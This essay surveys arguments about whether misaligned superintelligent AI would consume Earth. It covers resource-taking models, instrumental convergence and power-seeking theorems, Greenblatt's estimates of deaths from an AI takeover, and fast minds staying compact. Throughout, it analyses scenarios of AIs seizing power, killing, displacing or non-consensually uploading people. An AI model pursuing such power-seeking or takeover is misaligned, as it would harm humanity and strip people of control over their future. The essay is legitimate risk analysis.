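| Points per Earth cell (w) | Score if it burns Earth | Score if it spares Earth | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | burns Earth |
| 0.4 | 10 | 9 | burns Earth |
| 0.6 | 10 | 11 | spares Earth |

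The cut-off is the same with a million Space cells. In the last row, Earth is safe only because it already looks the way the agent wants. If some of Earth's cells had started switched off, the agent would have burned some cells to switch on others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that caring about Earth isn't enough to protect people if the AI wants Earth to be different from how people want it.

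The general theorem is weaker than the toy example because it proves only that the agent will take something from the region, which could be the power from a single solar panel in a desert. The agent in the Bit Universe takes everything because every cell is equally easy to burn. The theorem also requires that the agent can work out the best plan, and that the resources it takes are worth more than those it uses to take them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this last condition would hold on Earth because people have so easily produced a surplus from its resources.

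### How much caring would be enough?

The size of Space made no difference in the example because the agent valued the millionth cell as much as the first. Many human wants aren't like that. If the agent's score for Space is instead the natural logarithm of the number of cells switched on, each extra cell is worth less than the one before. With ten Space cells, burning Earth raises the score from ln 5 to ln 10, a gain of about 0.69. With a million, it raises the score from ln 500,000 to ln 500,005, a gain of about 0.00001.

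An agent that valued an intact Earth at 0.001 points would therefore burn it in the small universe and spare it in the large one. For agents like this, Schmidhuber is right that plenty of resources elsewhere would protect people. But an agent that gave an intact Earth no value would burn it in both universes, because it would still gain 0.00001 points by doing so in the large one.

The argument that an AI would take Earth therefore assumes either that the AI is completely indifferent to what is there, or that it keeps valuing extra resources so highly that they outweigh whatever it does care about. Always wanting a little more isn't enough to meet the second condition. The AI with the red car might always prefer a little more certainty, but certainty can't go above 100%, so each extra star adds less than the one before. A slight fondness for people, or the trouble of fighting them, could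 then be enough to make it leave Earth alone.

Soares answers that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting its values right altogether. The model can't settle this, because it is a claim about how AI training works. A commenter on his post estimates that killing humans would add between a billionth and a trillionth to an AI's total resources. If so, even a very weak preference for sparing them would be important.

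Even if most AIs had such preferences, a few with none could still take Earth unless the others stopped them.

### Would most goals lead an AI to take more?

Several philosophers think Omohundro and Bostrom claimed too much. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him with his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because he doesn't think the money is worth the time it would take to get.

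He then asks what an AI would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires, with no outcome favoured in advance. He proves that in a one-off decision between any two options, the AI would be equally likely to prefer either. He does find biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its current desires and having more choices later, but none towards survival or gathering resources. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

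Gallow's AI has random desires about every detail of how the world might go, so it is as likely to love an untouched Earth as to hate it. Defenders of the thesis have simpler goals in mind. Their version, set out in the explainer *Instrumental convergence*, is about what would serve "most compactly describable goals". An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, for example, would be indifferent to whether Earth stayed untouched. This is a fair answer to Gallow, but it fits badly with the supplement, in which Yudkowsky and Soares rely on AIs having messy and complicated goals.

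A one in two chance that an AI would leave Earth alone is not very reassuring, and it depends on how the options are counted. An AI could leave Earth as it is, turn it into computers, mine it for ships or cover it with solar panels. If these four were equally likely, Earth would have a one in four chance of being left alone. Listing more ways of leaving it alone would raise that chance.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects in this way to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They show that agents with most goals would avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single state and staying on leaves many states open. Thorstad adds a place called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will choose to go there.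 The objection is good, but it doesn't affect the model in which Earth gets burned, because that model doesn't count goals or options. The model applies to any agent that is indifferent to a region and could use what is there.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that a reason to do something is always a reason to do it rather than something else. Nearly every AI might have a reason to gather extreme amounts of resources rather than none. This would be dangerous only if AIs often had to choose between those two options, but usually they could gather a moderate amount. For many goals a moderate amount is just as good, just as a dollar is as good as a million for buying a stick of gum.

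Calculating pi is different, because an AI could always use more computers. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He adds that pursuing a huge amount of resources is harder and riskier than pursuing a moderate amount, even if having more would be better. For example, he would be happy to have many millions of dollars but would rather not chase them.

That is a good reason to expect restraint from a weak AI with a lot to lose. It applies less well to a civilisation that already runs mines and factories across the solar system, which might find taking Earth fairly easy too. Yudkowsky would also say that AI companies don't pick goals at random from all possible goals, and that an AI as easily satisfied as Sharadin's gum buyer wouldn't make them much money.

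In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that Benson-Tilsen and Soares show only that an AI with no concern for people would treat people badly, just as he grinds coffee beans without worrying about their welfare. In their model, the value that the agent puts on each region is an input, so if its designers gave the human region a high value, the agent would move resources to Earth instead of taking them away.

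Benson-Tilsen and Soares largely agree. They say the ways to avoid the danger are to give the AI the right goals or not to build powerful agents that maximise anything. The disagreement is over whether designers will manage this. Thorstad offers a small test in the later paper. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that AIs can understand what people would object to, but it is little evidence of what a much more powerful AI would do when it had something to gain.

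Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the idea that power helps with most goals has some truth but may not be much use for prediction. Often nobody can tell which of an AI's options would give it more power without knowing what it wants. The idea is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would be in a position at least as good as any other, whatever its goals.

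A civilisation that thinks a million times faster than people and has its own industry might well be in that situation. If so, Tarsney's result is a reason to expect it to want control of Earth. But it could control Earth and leave it intact, so whether it would use Earth up depends on what else it wants.

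## The view that AI would expand everywhere but spare humans cheaply

Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, two AI safety researchers, accept much of the argument that AI would take Earth. They expect that if misaligned AIs held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, the AIs' industry would destroy the places where people live. But they think sparing people would take so few resources that even a very weak motive could be enough, and that AIs might well have one.

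Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, estimated in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing humans would add only a billionth to a trillionth to an AI's resources. Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, agreed with the comment "approximately in full", according to a reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks people would happily spend much more than that on things like treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they're fairly sure don't exist.

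Greenblatt gave more detailed estimates in Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would carry about a 25% chance of human extinction and would, on average, kill about half of the people now alive. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. He also doubts that the exact figures should change what anyone does, because people would lose control of the future even if they all survived.

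### The price of sparing people

Christiano thinks the most likely way for an indifferent AI to kill people is by ruining Earth's climate as its industry grows. He considers this a much bigger danger than a Dyson swarm blocking the sunlight. He also thinks burning the biosphere would barely speed the AI up, so the main drawback of sparing people would be the delay from building more carefully. He guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year, or only hours or days if AI progress were as sudden as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

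Greenblatt also thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. A few distant galaxies would slip out of reach in the meantime, but he expects the loss to be well under a billionth of what the AIs could eventually have. The price depends on what the AI preserves:

| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's guess at the delay | Share of long-run resources |
|---|---|---|
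| An intact Earth | under 3 years, probably under 1 | probably less than a billionth |
| Living people, in shelters | probably under a month | less than for an intact Earth |
| Uploaded minds only | long enough to scan everyone | perhaps a trillionth |

In the comments under his notes, Greenblatt explains how an AI could keep people alive without keeping the Earth intact. It would expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, hold back while it moved everyone into them, and then carry on. Giving humanity a whole star later would be a negligible loss to the AI compared with that first delay, provided it was patient and didn't prefer nearby stars.

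An AI that provided only the shelters could still boil the oceans. People would survive but be displaced. The chance that people keep the Earth must therefore be lower than the chance that they survive, but Greenblatt doesn't estimate it separately. Soares replied that humans would at best end up as something like zoo animals, and he assumed Greenblatt agreed.

Shulman's answer to the worry that people might build a rival AI also involves close supervision. He says the first AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, and that they wouldn't use much energy compared with a human body. That would remove a reason to kill people, but the AI wouldn't be leaving human societies alone.

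### Whether uploading counts as survival

The option in the table that would make the AI give up the fewest resources is a form of absorption, in which it would scan people's brains, run them as emulations and use the Earth for its own purposes. Greenblatt has said that keeping people physically alive might take anywhere from the same amount of resources to a thousand times more. The amounts could be similar because scanning everyone would also delay the expansion.

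In his estimates, an upload counts as a death, even if the copy is perfect, when the person hasn't agreed to it and would still object after thinking it over. He also counts it as death if the AI, without informed consent, changes a person's wishes so much that they become someone very different.

One reader objected that an AI could make people choose between dying, living in a basic shelter and having a far better life as an upload. The reader expected most to choose uploading, but thought this would be ambiguous consent at best. Greenblatt replied that an AI with some concern for people would naturally avoid uploading anyone who saw it as death, since keeping them alive would take so few extra resources. He doesn't think counting every upload without informed consent as a death would change his numbers much. Another reader suspected that many people, especially religious people, would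 find uploading more frightening than an ordinary death.

An AI could also store the scans and never run them. Greenblatt counts that as death but doesn't expect it, because running some of the uploads would take so few resources that almost any motive would be enough. The comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay with a similar view of humanity's prospects, include a possibility that would take even fewer resources. The AI could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

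Uploading could in principle leave a society alone. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the same debate, suggests that the simplest way for an AI to be kind would be to upload people and their surroundings and let them run undisturbed on a fixed allowance of computing power. If people chose this freely, they could carry on much as before. But anyone uploaded against their will would lose their home on Earth, whether or not the upload was really them. Uploaded people would also depend on the AI to keep the computer running and not to edit them.

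### Why an AI might want people to live

Greenblatt thinks it's about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care slightly about people, or someone else might reward them for sparing people. He thinks each is more than 50% likely, and the second contributes more to his estimate. If both were 60% likely and independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%.

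In a comment on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano argues that AIs may care slightly about humans. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on giving such creatures what they want. Humans are the only known example of highly intelligent minds, so he finds it odd to be confident that AIs would care a million times less. An AI with many messy preferences would also have many chances for at least one of them to be kind.

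Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to about ten accidents of human history, including the need to trade favours and the habit of using empathy to understand others. AIs wouldn't share that history. Christiano thinks the list weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because kindness looks less like a fluke if it can arise in ten separate ways. AI training could also produce kindness in other ways, since developers train AIs to imitate human writing and reward them for treating people well.

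Soares has a different objection, that kindness can take many forms and most of them might be bad for people. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but he would rather spend the money on helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might likewise turn humans into something they would hate to be. Christiano replies that most people would try something else if they found that the creature they were trying to help hated the help. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people alive but warp them, though for this question that isn't much better than killing them.

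How humans treat animals also counts against Christiano. One commenter pointed out that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them, so a weak preference for kindness does little good if a stronger preference conflicts with it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* reasonably answers that farm animals suffer because they are useful, and a superintelligent AI would have no use for people. That doesn't remove the reason to take their land, however. In the comments, a reader cites Yudkowsky's example of a billionaire who won't give away $77. The reply is that rich people do give to some causes, and that humanity as a whole would be an unusually noticeable one.

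Another commenter asked why an AI with a tiny wish to protect people wouldn't also have a tiny wish to see its enemies suffer. Christiano agreed that it might and said he was arguing only against the idea that AIs would have no feelings about people either way.

#### Trade and bargains with strangers

An AI could also keep people so that it could sell them to any aliens it later met who cared about humans. Soares thinks it's plausible that an AI would save brain scans for this purpose, but he expects most versions of this to involve a step that most people would call death. The scans might also sit in storage for a billion years.

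One proposed motive is acausal trade, a bargain between agents who never meet or communicate. Suppose an AI wants only to calculate the digits of pi. Another civilisation, too far away for any signal to pass between them, has kept control of its own AIs and wants people like us to survive. Each side might still be able to work out how the other thinks. The distant civilisation decides to calculate some digits of pi if AIs like ours spare their makers. If our AI predicts this, it can get more digits calculated by sparing us, although it will never see them.

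The distant civilisation could also simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward those that treat their humans well. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to treat them well too. Even without a deal, an AI might take its own choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere will choose. It might then be kind to weaker creatures in the hope that other powerful minds will be kind to whatever it cares about.

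All this requires an AI that takes such reasoning seriously and cares about things it will never see, and someone willing to spend resources on saving humans in particular. Soares argues that distant well-wishers would have too many other uses for their resources. Greenblatt accepts that this is probably true of most of them, but replies that a tiny fraction would be enough to save one small species. Neither can offer much evidence, since nobody knows who is out there.

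A commenter on Greenblatt's notes is much more pessimistic and puts the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%. The commenter gives about 1% to kindness from training, 1% to bargains with humans in other branches of history where they kept control, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. On training, the commenter argues that developers who could make an AI care about people properly would probably have prevented the takeover too. This overlooks partial success, the case Christiano has in mind. The argument about other branches is better. If humanity loses, its chance of losing was probably high, so few humans would survive in other branches to offer anything in exchange for a rescue.

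### When a small motive is not enough

Greenblatt thinks that even if AIs had a small motive to spare people, there's about a 20% chance it wouldn't save most of them.

The AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a one-month delay would reduce the value of its plans by about 0.08%, more than 800,000 times the billionth in Greenblatt's estimate. If a fast-thinking AI measured the wait in subjective time, even a slight dislike of waiting could make the delay unbearable, because a month at a million-fold speed-up is about 83,000 subjective years.

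Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over and would be more willing to make deals with people. It would also care less about distant galaxies, which take a long time to reach. But this might make Earth's resources more tempting, because they are close.

A second danger is a race between AIs that can't agree to slow down. A month's delay would barely affect a civilisation as a whole, but it could leave one competitor far behind. If AI industry doubled every month, an AI that paused for a month would end up half the size of its rivals. Christiano, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, called conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Another contributor to the debate thought that competition might also weed out AIs that cared about people. A patient AI could avoid being weeded out by putting power first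 and being kind to people later, but they might all be dead by then.

The AI might also never get round to sparing humans. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities that are mostly unrelated to their other work, even when doing so would take few resources. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

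### How the estimates combine

Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing practically all power by means other than deals with humans that the AIs mostly keep. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to every human dying within 300 years.

He starts with deaths from industrial expansion. He multiplies an 85% chance that AIs have a small motive to spare people by an 80% chance that this motive is enough. That gives a 68% chance of avoiding these deaths, which he rounds to 70%. He also gives a 30% chance that AIs would care much more, enough to devote over a thousandth of their resources to people. This would usually overcome impatience or competition, so he lowers the chance that the motive is too weak from 20% to 15%, which brings the result to 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which raises it slightly more. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion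 kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

He thinks it is less likely that AIs would actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. Training involves humans so much that an AI might end up with odd preferences about them, but he expects most AIs to drop such specific preferences on reflection.

The takeover itself could also kill people. A weak AI might need to kill many people to win, while a strong one might not need to kill anyone and might find human allies useful for a while. Greenblatt is somewhat reassured that coups usually kill only a small part of a country's population. Two readers objected that people who stage a coup want a population to rule, and an AI wouldn't need one. He replied that people who stage coups don't always want one either, and that an AI could often do better by building power slowly than by provoking a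 fight.

| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | about 30% |
| AIs that want to kill or transform people | 8% | 4% | no figure |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | no figure | 5% | about 25% |
| All causes | no figure | about 25% | about 50% |

His totals roughly follow from his separate estimates. The chance of escaping all three kinds of extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 78%, so the chance of extinction is 22%, which he rounds up to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. This adds 26 percentage points, for a total of about 50%.

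The result depends heavily on the first number. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with the pessimistic commenter's 15% lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70% to 12%. Greenblatt has also revised his estimates. In an earlier comment under Soares's post, he put the chance that a takeover would kill literally everyone at about one in three, and he later lowered his figure for the death of more than 99% of people to about 20%.

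### Caring slightly and paying slightly

Another reader thought Greenblatt had too readily assumed that an AI that cares slightly about people would give up a small share of its resources for them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than set aside 1% for apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer that people live but want an extra galaxy more.

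*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives the number of galaxies in the reachable universe as about 4 billion, so a billionth of them is four galaxies, or about 400 billion stars. The commenter who gave the 10–15% estimate imagined an AI that would sacrifice a little of this to avoid killing people. It loses one point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses, so sparing 8 billion people is worth 8 million stars to it. If sparing them took a billionth of its resources, this AI would let everyone die. It wouldn't give up even a trillionth to upload them, since that would be 400 million stars.

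Greenblatt replied that he means a stronger kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources for people however much it had. He thinks this is quite natural, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. That is a reasonable claim about humans, but requiring this stronger kind of caring makes his 85% harder to accept. The figure has to be the chance that an AI would give up as much as a few galaxies for people, rather than the chance that it would slightly prefer them to live. Trade doesn't avoid the problem, because someone would have to offer the AI at least as much as it gave up.

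### Few deaths or extinction

John Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt on LessWrong in 2026, agrees with some of his approach but expects a takeover to be much deadlier than Greenblatt does. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number in zoo-like conditions, a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1% of people, and an 8% chance of something in between. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. If it does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die.

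One of his reasons is that people would fight back as the oceans boiled, and would either win early or convince the AI that it had to wipe them out. This is a good objection to treating deaths from the takeover and deaths from industry as separate problems. It applies less well once the AI is so powerful that resistance doesn't threaten it, which is the situation Shulman describes with his guards.

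Levin also argues that only a narrow range of circumstances would kill about half of humanity. He compares this to fatal airliner crashes, most of which kill either nearly everyone on board or only a few people, because few combinations of speed and angle produce a force that kills about half. He admits that the comparison is loose. Passengers all go through the same impact, while people live all over the planet, and past plagues have killed a third or more of a region's population without killing the rest.

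His most serious objection is that a misaligned AI might not weigh gains and losses sensibly. When today's AIs defy people, he says, they are usually behaving in a deluded or openly malicious way. An AI like that might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests and sparing them would take few resources.

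## The view that fast minds would stay close together

In all three positions so far, AI minds spread through space, whatever happens to people on Earth. A smaller group of writers expects fast minds to stay close together, because the faster a mind thinks, the longer the wait for any signal would seem to it.

### How speed-up stretches distance

No signal travels faster than light, so every message involves a minimum wait. In subjective time, the wait is:

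subjective delay = speed-up × distance / speed of light

| One-way trip | Clock time for light | At 1,000 times human speed | At a million times | At a billion times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km, across a large city | 0.00005 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 50 seconds | 14 hours |
| To the far side of Earth | 0.067 seconds | 67 seconds | 19 hours | 2 years |
| To the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes | 15 days | 41 years |
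| To the Sun | 8.3 minutes | 6 days | 16 years | 16,000 years |
| To the nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years | 4.2 million years | 4.2 billion years |

Waiting for a reply doubles every figure. A million-fold mind that called the Moon would wait a month for an answer.

Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, notes that optical fibre carries signals at about 70% of the speed of light, which would turn the 19 hours into 26. He also cites a trend for users' bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, to grow by 50% a year. At that rate, bandwidth would take 34 years to catch up with a million-fold speed-up, but the delay set by the speed of light would remain.

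### Separate cultures on one planet

*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a LessWrong essay by Jacob Cannell (2011), describes what these delays might do to a society. For most of history, people came up with new words and customs faster than news of them could reach distant groups, so languages and cultures drifted apart. Modern communications have largely reversed this drift, but Cannell expects a million-fold speed-up to bring it back. Groups would be unable to browse the web in the usual way, and each would have to keep its own copy of most of the internet. He estimates that the Indo-European languages spread from their common ancestor over five or six thousand years, which a million-fold society would live through in about two days.

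Cannell then considers a billion-fold speed-up, but some of his figures are wrong. He says light would cover 300 centimetres in a subjective second, but it would cover only 30. He also says that sending a mind of 10¹⁴ bytes over all the transatlantic fibre of 2011 would take about ten seconds, or hundreds of thousands of subjective years. At the capacity he gives, 8 terabits per second, it would take 100 seconds, or about 3,200 subjective years.

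The slower light strengthens his argument that very fast minds must be small. He thinks the core of a mind a billion times faster than a human's would have to fit inside a desktop computer. If signals had to cross it in a tenth of a subjective second, it could be at most 3 centimetres wide.

Cannell's argument about culture is less convincing at a million-fold speed-up. He compares that world to the Roman Empire, but a message would reach the far side of Earth in a day or so of subjective time. Roman letters took weeks to reach distant provinces, and the empire still held together for centuries. At a billion-fold speed-up, the same message would take two subjective years, and his view that a singleton or even a looser world government would be unlikely seems much more reasonable.

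He concludes that "the future lies in innerspace, not outerspace". He expects AIs to spend most of their time in simulated worlds that run at their own speed, because they'll find the physical universe slow and boring. In the comments he says his case rests on economics rather than patience, since improving computers would pay off much sooner than building starships.

Cannell also asks why Antarctica is still not colonised, when it is far easier to reach than another planet. But a few thousand people work there every summer, so a place can attract some people even if it has almost no appeal to most.

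### A city at the bottom of the sea

Keith Henson (2012), in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, reached a similar conclusion after years in the L5 Society, a group that campaigned for space settlements. He expects uploaded people to keep speeding up to outdo one another, because quick thinking is attractive. That motive might not apply to AIs that were never human, but his example of trading firms might. These firms already pay to put their computers close to the stock exchange's network, because a program that is a few microseconds behind its rivals loses money.

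Several of Henson's delays for a million-fold speed-up are too long:

| Round trip | Henson's figure | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| To the far side of Earth | 3 days | 1.5 days |
| To the Moon | 2 months | 30 days |
| Across Earth's orbit | 2,169 years | 63 years |
| To a ship 10 light years away | 20 million years | 20 million years |

The error about Earth's orbit affects Henson's argument. He gives up on surrounding a star with computers, and remarks that two thousand years is a long time for a single polity to wait for a response. The correct wait is sixty-three years, which is less than a human lifetime.

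He then asks how big a community could be if its members wanted to talk as people do on the phone, waiting no more than two subjective seconds for a reply. At a million-fold speed-up that is two microseconds, long enough for light to travel 300 metres and back. He imagines a sphere 300 metres across, deep in the ocean, where cold water could carry off the heat. If each mind took up a 10-centimetre cube, a single layer over the surface would hold 28 million minds.

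Henson allows each mind 20 kilowatts, a thousand times what a human brain uses, because he assumes the hardware would be a thousand times more efficient. A litre of seawater per second would carry away that much heat while warming by about 5°C. The whole sphere would use about 565 gigawatts, slightly more than the 540 he gives, and cooling it would take more water than flows down the Mississippi.

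If the minds ran another ten times faster, the sphere would be a tenth as wide and have room for a hundredth as many minds. At 100 million times human speed, the community would have 2,800 members.

### Hanson's cities of emulations

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a slower version in more detail. He imagines an economy run by ems, which are computer emulations of human brains, typically running at about a thousand times human speed. He estimates that ems at this speed could meet comfortably in virtual reality if they were within 15 kilometres of each other, because signal delays would then be shorter than their reaction times. Light travels 15 kilometres and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which would feel like a tenth of a second to such an em, so his estimate looks right.

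Hanson's standard is also 20 times stricter than Henson's. It would limit a community of minds running a million times faster than human ones to 15 metres across, while Henson's would let a community running a thousand times faster cover 300 kilometres. How close fast minds would have to stay therefore depends on what they want to do together. Sharing an office requires much shorter delays than talking by phone, and letters work with almost any delay.

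Hanson expects most ems to live in a few dense, hot cities, with cooling pipes taking up about half the volume. This suggests that Henson's population limit comes from placing minds in a single layer rather than from the speed of light. If minds filled half the volume of Henson's sphere, it would hold 7 billion. They would need over seven times as much power as humanity uses now, so the need to remove heat could limit their numbers long before distance did.

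Moving objects would take longer than sending messages. A truck going at 50 kilometres an hour takes 18 minutes to cross 15 kilometres, which would feel like 12 days to an em that thinks a thousand times faster than a human. For the same em, a three-day flight to the Moon would last eight subjective years, and a seven-month flight to Mars nearly 600. Hanson says that slow transport would encourage very local production and "hugely" discourage space travel.

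But he is talking about the age of ems, which he guesses will last only a year or two by the clock, so the flight to Mars could take up a third of it or more. By contrast, Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, models a distant future in which humanity's descendants spread out from Earth in a steady wave of colonists, held back only by nature and each other.

### Smart's inner space

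The futurist John Smart goes further than Cannell or Henson. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilisations retreat into "inner space", becoming ever smaller, denser and more efficient until they end up in something like a black hole. He thinks a black hole might be an ideal computer. Clocks also run slowly near one, so a civilisation there could skip ahead to the far future and perhaps merge with others that had done the same.

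Smart (2021) bases part of this view on history, saying in *The Goodness of the Universe* that the most complex networks have always moved towards smaller and denser forms. Centauri Dreams also explains a physical reason. Signals have less far to travel in a smaller machine, so a civilisation that shrinks avoids the delays caused by the speed of light.

Smart compares the universe to a growing organism to argue that the trend would hold for civilisations everywhere. Embryos nearly always develop in the same order, and those that fail usually fail early. He thinks civilisations that stay in ordinary space would likewise be "developmental failures", and very rare among mature ones.

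This comparison is the weakest part of the hypothesis. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection has acted on many generations of them. For the comparison to hold, universes would have to reproduce and face selection too. Smart accepts that his view needs something like this, and some cosmologists have proposed it, but nobody has shown that it happens. He says proof may have to wait for a future science of networks.

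Computers may also have little room left to shrink. Sandberg estimates that those made of ordinary matter could switch about 100,000 times faster than today's before the energy involved broke their chemical bonds. That is only 17 doublings. Cannell hopes new physics will allow more, but he concedes space travel would make sense if this kind of growth ended completely.

### Ćirković's city-states

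Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, reaches a similar view without relying on black holes. He contrasts the "empire-state", which keeps taking over new stars, with the "city-state", which stays compact and tries to make the best use of what it has. He had already used the comparison with Bradbury, and here he gives several reasons to expect city-states:

- Expansion beyond a certain size makes a civilisation less efficient, because of delays, limited bandwidth and noise.
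- Minds without genes may lose the urge to spread, a point he had also made with Bradbury.
- Better technology gets more out of local resources. Ćirković says the gravity of a dead star could supply at least ten times more energy than fusion.
- Empires tend to cost more than they bring in, especially if someone resists them.
- Colonists would damage or replace the living things they found on other planets.
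- A government could turn its colonial forces against its own citizens.

He expects the AI city-states to stay interested in the outside world, watching the galaxy carefully and sending out tiny probes, much as ancient Greek cities kept scouts and agents abroad. The AI city-states might also bring resources home from nearby systems.

Ćirković is right that minds without genes needn't want what animals want, but they could still want more matter, as Bostrom's AI that calculates the digits of pi would. Selection could also continue without biology. If some software minds copied themselves and spread while others didn't, the ones that spread would become more common.

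Ćirković's city-state is also small only compared with a galaxy, since he defines an advanced civilisation as one that uses all the energy of its home planetary system. At a million-fold speed-up, a message would take nearly 32 subjective years to cross Earth's orbit, so by Henson's standards the city-state would be a vast collection of isolated towns. Ćirković's model makes more sense for minds that care about efficiency and are happy to think slowly.

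### Compact civilisations as neighbours

A civilisation that stayed at home could still harm human societies. Thirty-four of Henson's spheres would use as much power as humanity does now, and about 3,000 would release heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A city-state that used all the energy in the solar system would also take the sunlight that people and plants depend on. Ćirković's ethical argument is about life on other planets, not about how a city-state should treat the slow society it came from.

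A reader asked Cannell whether fast AIs might leave slow humans alone, since communication delays would stop any one AI from using most of the planet. Cannell found it hard to generalise, but he expected that uploads and human-like AIs would be absorbed in their simulations, that they would still want energy and matter to run the simulations, and that many would care how Earth was managed. He also suspected that advanced civilisations would preserve much of the natural matter around them, because turning a planet into circuits destroys information about the real universe. This would give them a reason to preserve the Earth, but not necessarily the people on it.

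### Slower clocks and longer lives

The simplest reply to this view is that fast minds don't have to stay fast. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković pointed out that software can pause or slow down until a long voyage feels short. Hanson says the cost of running an emulated mind is roughly proportional to its speed, so a slower traveller would also cost less to run.

A whole society could slow down together. In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, Reiss and Feng (2025) suggest how even biological travellers could do this. The civilisation they describe lives on ships that move so close to the speed of light that time on board passes 10,000 times more slowly than outside. Crossing the Milky Way would take less than nine years on board, and nobody would return to find their friends long dead, because their friends would also live on ships. Software minds could make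 distances feel just as short without such extreme speeds by running 10,000 times slower than human minds.

The drawback is that the rest of the world doesn't slow down. Reiss and Feng warn that hostile civilisations could arise in what would seem a short time to the slowed society. A rival that took 10,000 years to develop would seem to take only one. Humans, too, would be fast by comparison. Slowing down therefore suits a traveller better than a trading firm with fast competitors, which would still have a reason to stay fast and close to its market.

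Patience might also grow with lifespan. One of Cannell's readers argued that living a million times longer should make up for thinking a million times faster. If a mind's hardware lasts 100 years and a probe takes 42 years to reach the nearest star at a tenth of the speed of light, the journey takes up 42% of the mind's life however fast it thinks. Another reader suggested that how much a machine cares about the future will depend on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can plan, and Cannell agreed.

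This may not be true of emulations. Hanson expects ems to become inflexible and uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries. At a million-fold speed-up, 300 subjective years last less than three hours. An em could store a young copy of itself to wake when the probe arrived, but the original that paid for the launch would have retired long before then.

Fast minds could also work on other projects while they waited, and send long letters instead of chatting. A reader of Henson's essay pointed out that Magellan's backers didn't spend three years doing nothing while his expedition sailed round the world.

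These replies show that a fast mind could settle distant places, but they give it no reason to do so. Most minds could still prefer to live where their work, friends and rivals are.

### One group is enough

Self-replicating probes don't need to communicate with anyone at home. Tim Freeman, another of Henson's readers, accepted that organised communities of fast minds might be small but denied that growth needs organisation. If each community produced more than one offshoot equally keen to produce its own, computers would still fill the universe, though they would belong to "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms".

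Starting this could take very little energy. The 10-kilogram probe from Ivliev's proposal, travelling at 1% of the speed of light, has about as much kinetic energy as one of Henson's spheres uses in 80 seconds. A real launch would take more, because some energy would be wasted and the probe would have to slow down on arrival, but a single community could probably manage it.

The more cultures there are, the likelier it is that at least one will try. If there are N independent groups and each has a chance p of ever sending out such a probe, the chance that nobody does is:

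(1 − p)^N

One of Cannell's readers imagined an isolated culture on each of the 126 billion acres of Earth's surface. If each culture had even a one in 10 billion chance of ever wanting to leave, the chance that all of them would stay would be about one in 300,000. Cannell's isolated cultures therefore make it harder to believe that all of them would stay.

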